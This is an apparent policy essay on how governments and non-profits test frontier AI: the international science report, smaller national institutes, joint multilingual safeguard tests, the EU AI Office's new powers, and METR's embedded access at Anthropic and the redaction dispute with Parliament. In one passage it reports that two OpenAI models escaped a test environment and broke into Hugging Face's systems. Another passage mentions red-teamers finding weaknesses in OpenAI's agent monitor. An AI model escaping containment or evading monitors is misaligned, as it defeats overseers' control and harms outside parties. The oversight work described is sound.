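Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a report on what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. Bengio chaired it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. A second followed in February 2026. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of a panel that advised the writers. The writers controlled the content, but the UK institute provided the secretariat.

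The arrangement combined a panel's legitimacy with an institute's staff. A minister in Brazil or Kenya has more reason to trust a report shaped by experts from many countries than one written entirely in London. The writers could also explain where experts disagreed, which is hard to see in one team's test results. Peter Kyle's reliance on the report in 2025 suggests that even a minister with an in-house team found this useful.

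The experts mostly had to work from tests that other people had run and published, so they could be no more up to date than the public evidence, which leaves out some results that the institutes keep secret. An annual report was also too slow for the subject, so Bengio's team began issuing shorter updates in October 2025. Better staff support could speed up the writing, but it would not give the experts access to unpublished results.

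### Paying other people to do the work

Several governments set up AI safety institutes without hiring a team as large as Britain's. Canada announced C$50 million for its institute in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. Much of the money goes to a research programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that already funded many leading AI scientists. Singapore gave the role to a university centre whose setup funding dates from 2022, before any government had an AI safety institute.

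France's institute, founded in January 2025, brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and a testing laboratory, without forming a new legal entity. South Korea put its institute inside a state-funded electronics research institute and planned to employ about 30 people. Japan's institute, which is part of an agency that promotes information technology, published guides to evaluation and red-teaming in 2024.

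These governments avoided the hardest part of Britain's approach, which was recruiting researchers into government. A professor with a CIFAR grant keeps a university job, so Canada doesn't have to match an AI company's salary or ask for an exemption from open competition. Using existing bodies also reduces the risk of duplicating their work. Araujo and colleagues discuss duplication, a common criticism of the early institutes.

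The disadvantage is that grant-funded academics usually choose their own questions and timetable. This suits research into why models misbehave, which may take years, but is poorly suited to pre-release testing, where a company may offer a model three weeks before launch and will want to know exactly who can use it.

A government that cannot afford 200 staff could still build a small technical team. Araujo and colleagues put the US institute's staff at around a dozen in October 2024. The institute had just tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using borrowed tests and working alongside a larger British team. If a mid-sized country wants to test models before their release, a dozen people who know how to run and repair an evaluation may be more useful to it than a large grant programme.

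### Tests that several countries ran together

The international network of institutes has run joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, for general knowledge, performance in several languages and the tendency to invent facts that were missing from a supplied text. They mainly wanted to learn whether different teams could get comparable results from the same model, and they found that small differences in how they set up the tests affected the results.

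Singapore then led a larger exercise in which institutes from several countries tested how well two public models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, refused harmful requests in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated thousands of prompts and had people who knew the languages check the models' answers. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. AI graders made enough mistakes that people still had to review their marks.

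A third exercise, in 2025, examined AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led those on hacking. This division fits the size and experience of the British team, but it also shows that Singapore's university centre was doing substantial technical work, so the label "coordinating institute" understates its role.

The language tests are the best argument for having many small institutes. Britain could hire Telugu speakers, but it has less reason to than India does, and someone who lives in a country will notice a harmful answer that a translator might miss. The tests needed no special access, since the models in the first two exercises were already public. The exercises show that a small institute can contribute to the science of testing, but they are weak evidence of whether it could persuade a company to share its next model before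 release.

### The EU's legal powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. From 2 August 2026, the office could demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to frontier models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

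These are the powers the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted for Britain. The unit that has to use them employs 36 people, so its engineers number at most about a third of the UK institute's technical staff. The AI Office began advertising for technology specialists in 2024, but offered only fixed-term contracts and accepted only EU citizens, so it shares some of the American institute's difficulties in hiring.

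The office also buys expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with modelling risks and building evaluations, in areas such as chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Contractors can supply tests faster than a new unit could write them. But the office needs practitioners of its own to know what to ask for and to tell when a test is broken. Thirty-six people could probably manage that, but they would find it much harder to copy the UK institute's four months of weekly meetings and repeated attacks on OpenAI's safeguards while also enforcing the law against dozens of companies.

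The office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in Europe, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

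Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests to Euractiv. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers stop people, or AI itself, from stealing their models, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. Some leading developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission. Separately, officials asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

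The question about outside evaluators could have a large effect. If the Commission decides that a developer gives evaluators too little access, it could press for more without hiring anyone. A developer that ignores the first request can expect a second, with a fine if it still does not answer. British ministers cannot threaten developers with such a fine.

So far, though, the published accounts describe only requests for information, with no model tests or fines. The Commission has not named the companies it asked, and outsiders cannot tell how good the answers were. The office has had its powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge it, but it has not yet shown that legal access leads to better testing than voluntary access.

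The office has also faced criticism for relying on others to tell it about problems. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The office did not yet have its enforcement powers, but a regulator whose own staff tested the same models might have had some warning of what they could do.

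### METR inside Anthropic

METR, the non-profit evaluator, has had deeper access to a developer than any government team is publicly known to have had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders could read the evidence and tell the public what they concluded.

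METR used its access to study whether AI was speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

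METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. On its main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

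METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but was much less sure of this. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) also points out that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier research.

The UK institute's directors warned the Prime Minister about the same trend three weeks later. METR got closer to measuring it with a handful of people because it could see the company's records, so the main constraint here was lack of access to information rather than the number of testers.

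### What Anthropic removed

A serious weakness of the arrangement was that readers could not check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk and describe much of what was missing.

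Redactions had seemed less of a problem a year earlier, when METR (2025) reviewed another Anthropic risk report and judged them justified on balance. Commercial secrecy matters more when the subject is how to speed up AI research, because the evidence could help a competitor speed up theirs.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

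Access to the private version of the August report helped METR make that judgment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. Readers of the public report alone would not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

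Parliament then tried to get the missing evidence. On 4 December, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give Liam Byrne's committee the full report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that having a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee prepared to protect it.

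### Does the tester have to be the government?

METR's record suggests that a capable testing team can be assembled outside government. METR's *Updates* lists pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In another project, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. The UK institute was doing similar work by July, so government institutes and non-profits are now competing to do much the same work.

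METR published a summary of its pre-release test of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic had reportedly not submitted the model to the UK institute. This difference in access fits the White House's objection to sharing models with a foreign government, and would be hard to explain by the quality of the testers.

METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the US institute's annual allocation. Donors may spread that over several years, but it would still pay for a strong team. METR can hire without civil service rules, and its director's job doesn't depend on whether a president likes the director's previous employer. But it has to keep its donors, and like the UK institute, it depends on companies' consent.

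Employing testers in government does less for their independence than it might seem to. The White House stopped the American institute from publishing, whereas METR, a private evaluator, was able to criticise a company in public. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company is sensible for both government and private evaluators.

Secret knowledge is a better reason to involve the government. In 2025 Anthropic described a tool it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to separate dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency's specialists supplied indicators of risk that a company could not safely have worked out alone. This is strong evidence that government expertise is valuable, but the specialists worked for a nuclear agency, not for the AI institute. A government may get much of this benefit by lending a few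 experts with security clearances to whoever runs the tests.

Officials also need someone they can consult at short notice and whose advice they can use in diplomacy. When an MP asked on 30 November whether the Foreign Secretary had discussed frontier AI with the United States, the minister who answered cited the institute's relationship with Anthropic, its continuing tests of models before deployment, and its work on technical standards for the G20 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). METR could brief the same minister, but it cannot negotiate standards on Britain's behalf, and its staff have no duty to put the government's questions first.

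Neither advantage gives the UK institute a right to see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from Byrne. The EU's AI Office could probably demand at least some of it and fine the company for refusing, but its small evaluation unit would then have to interpret the data.
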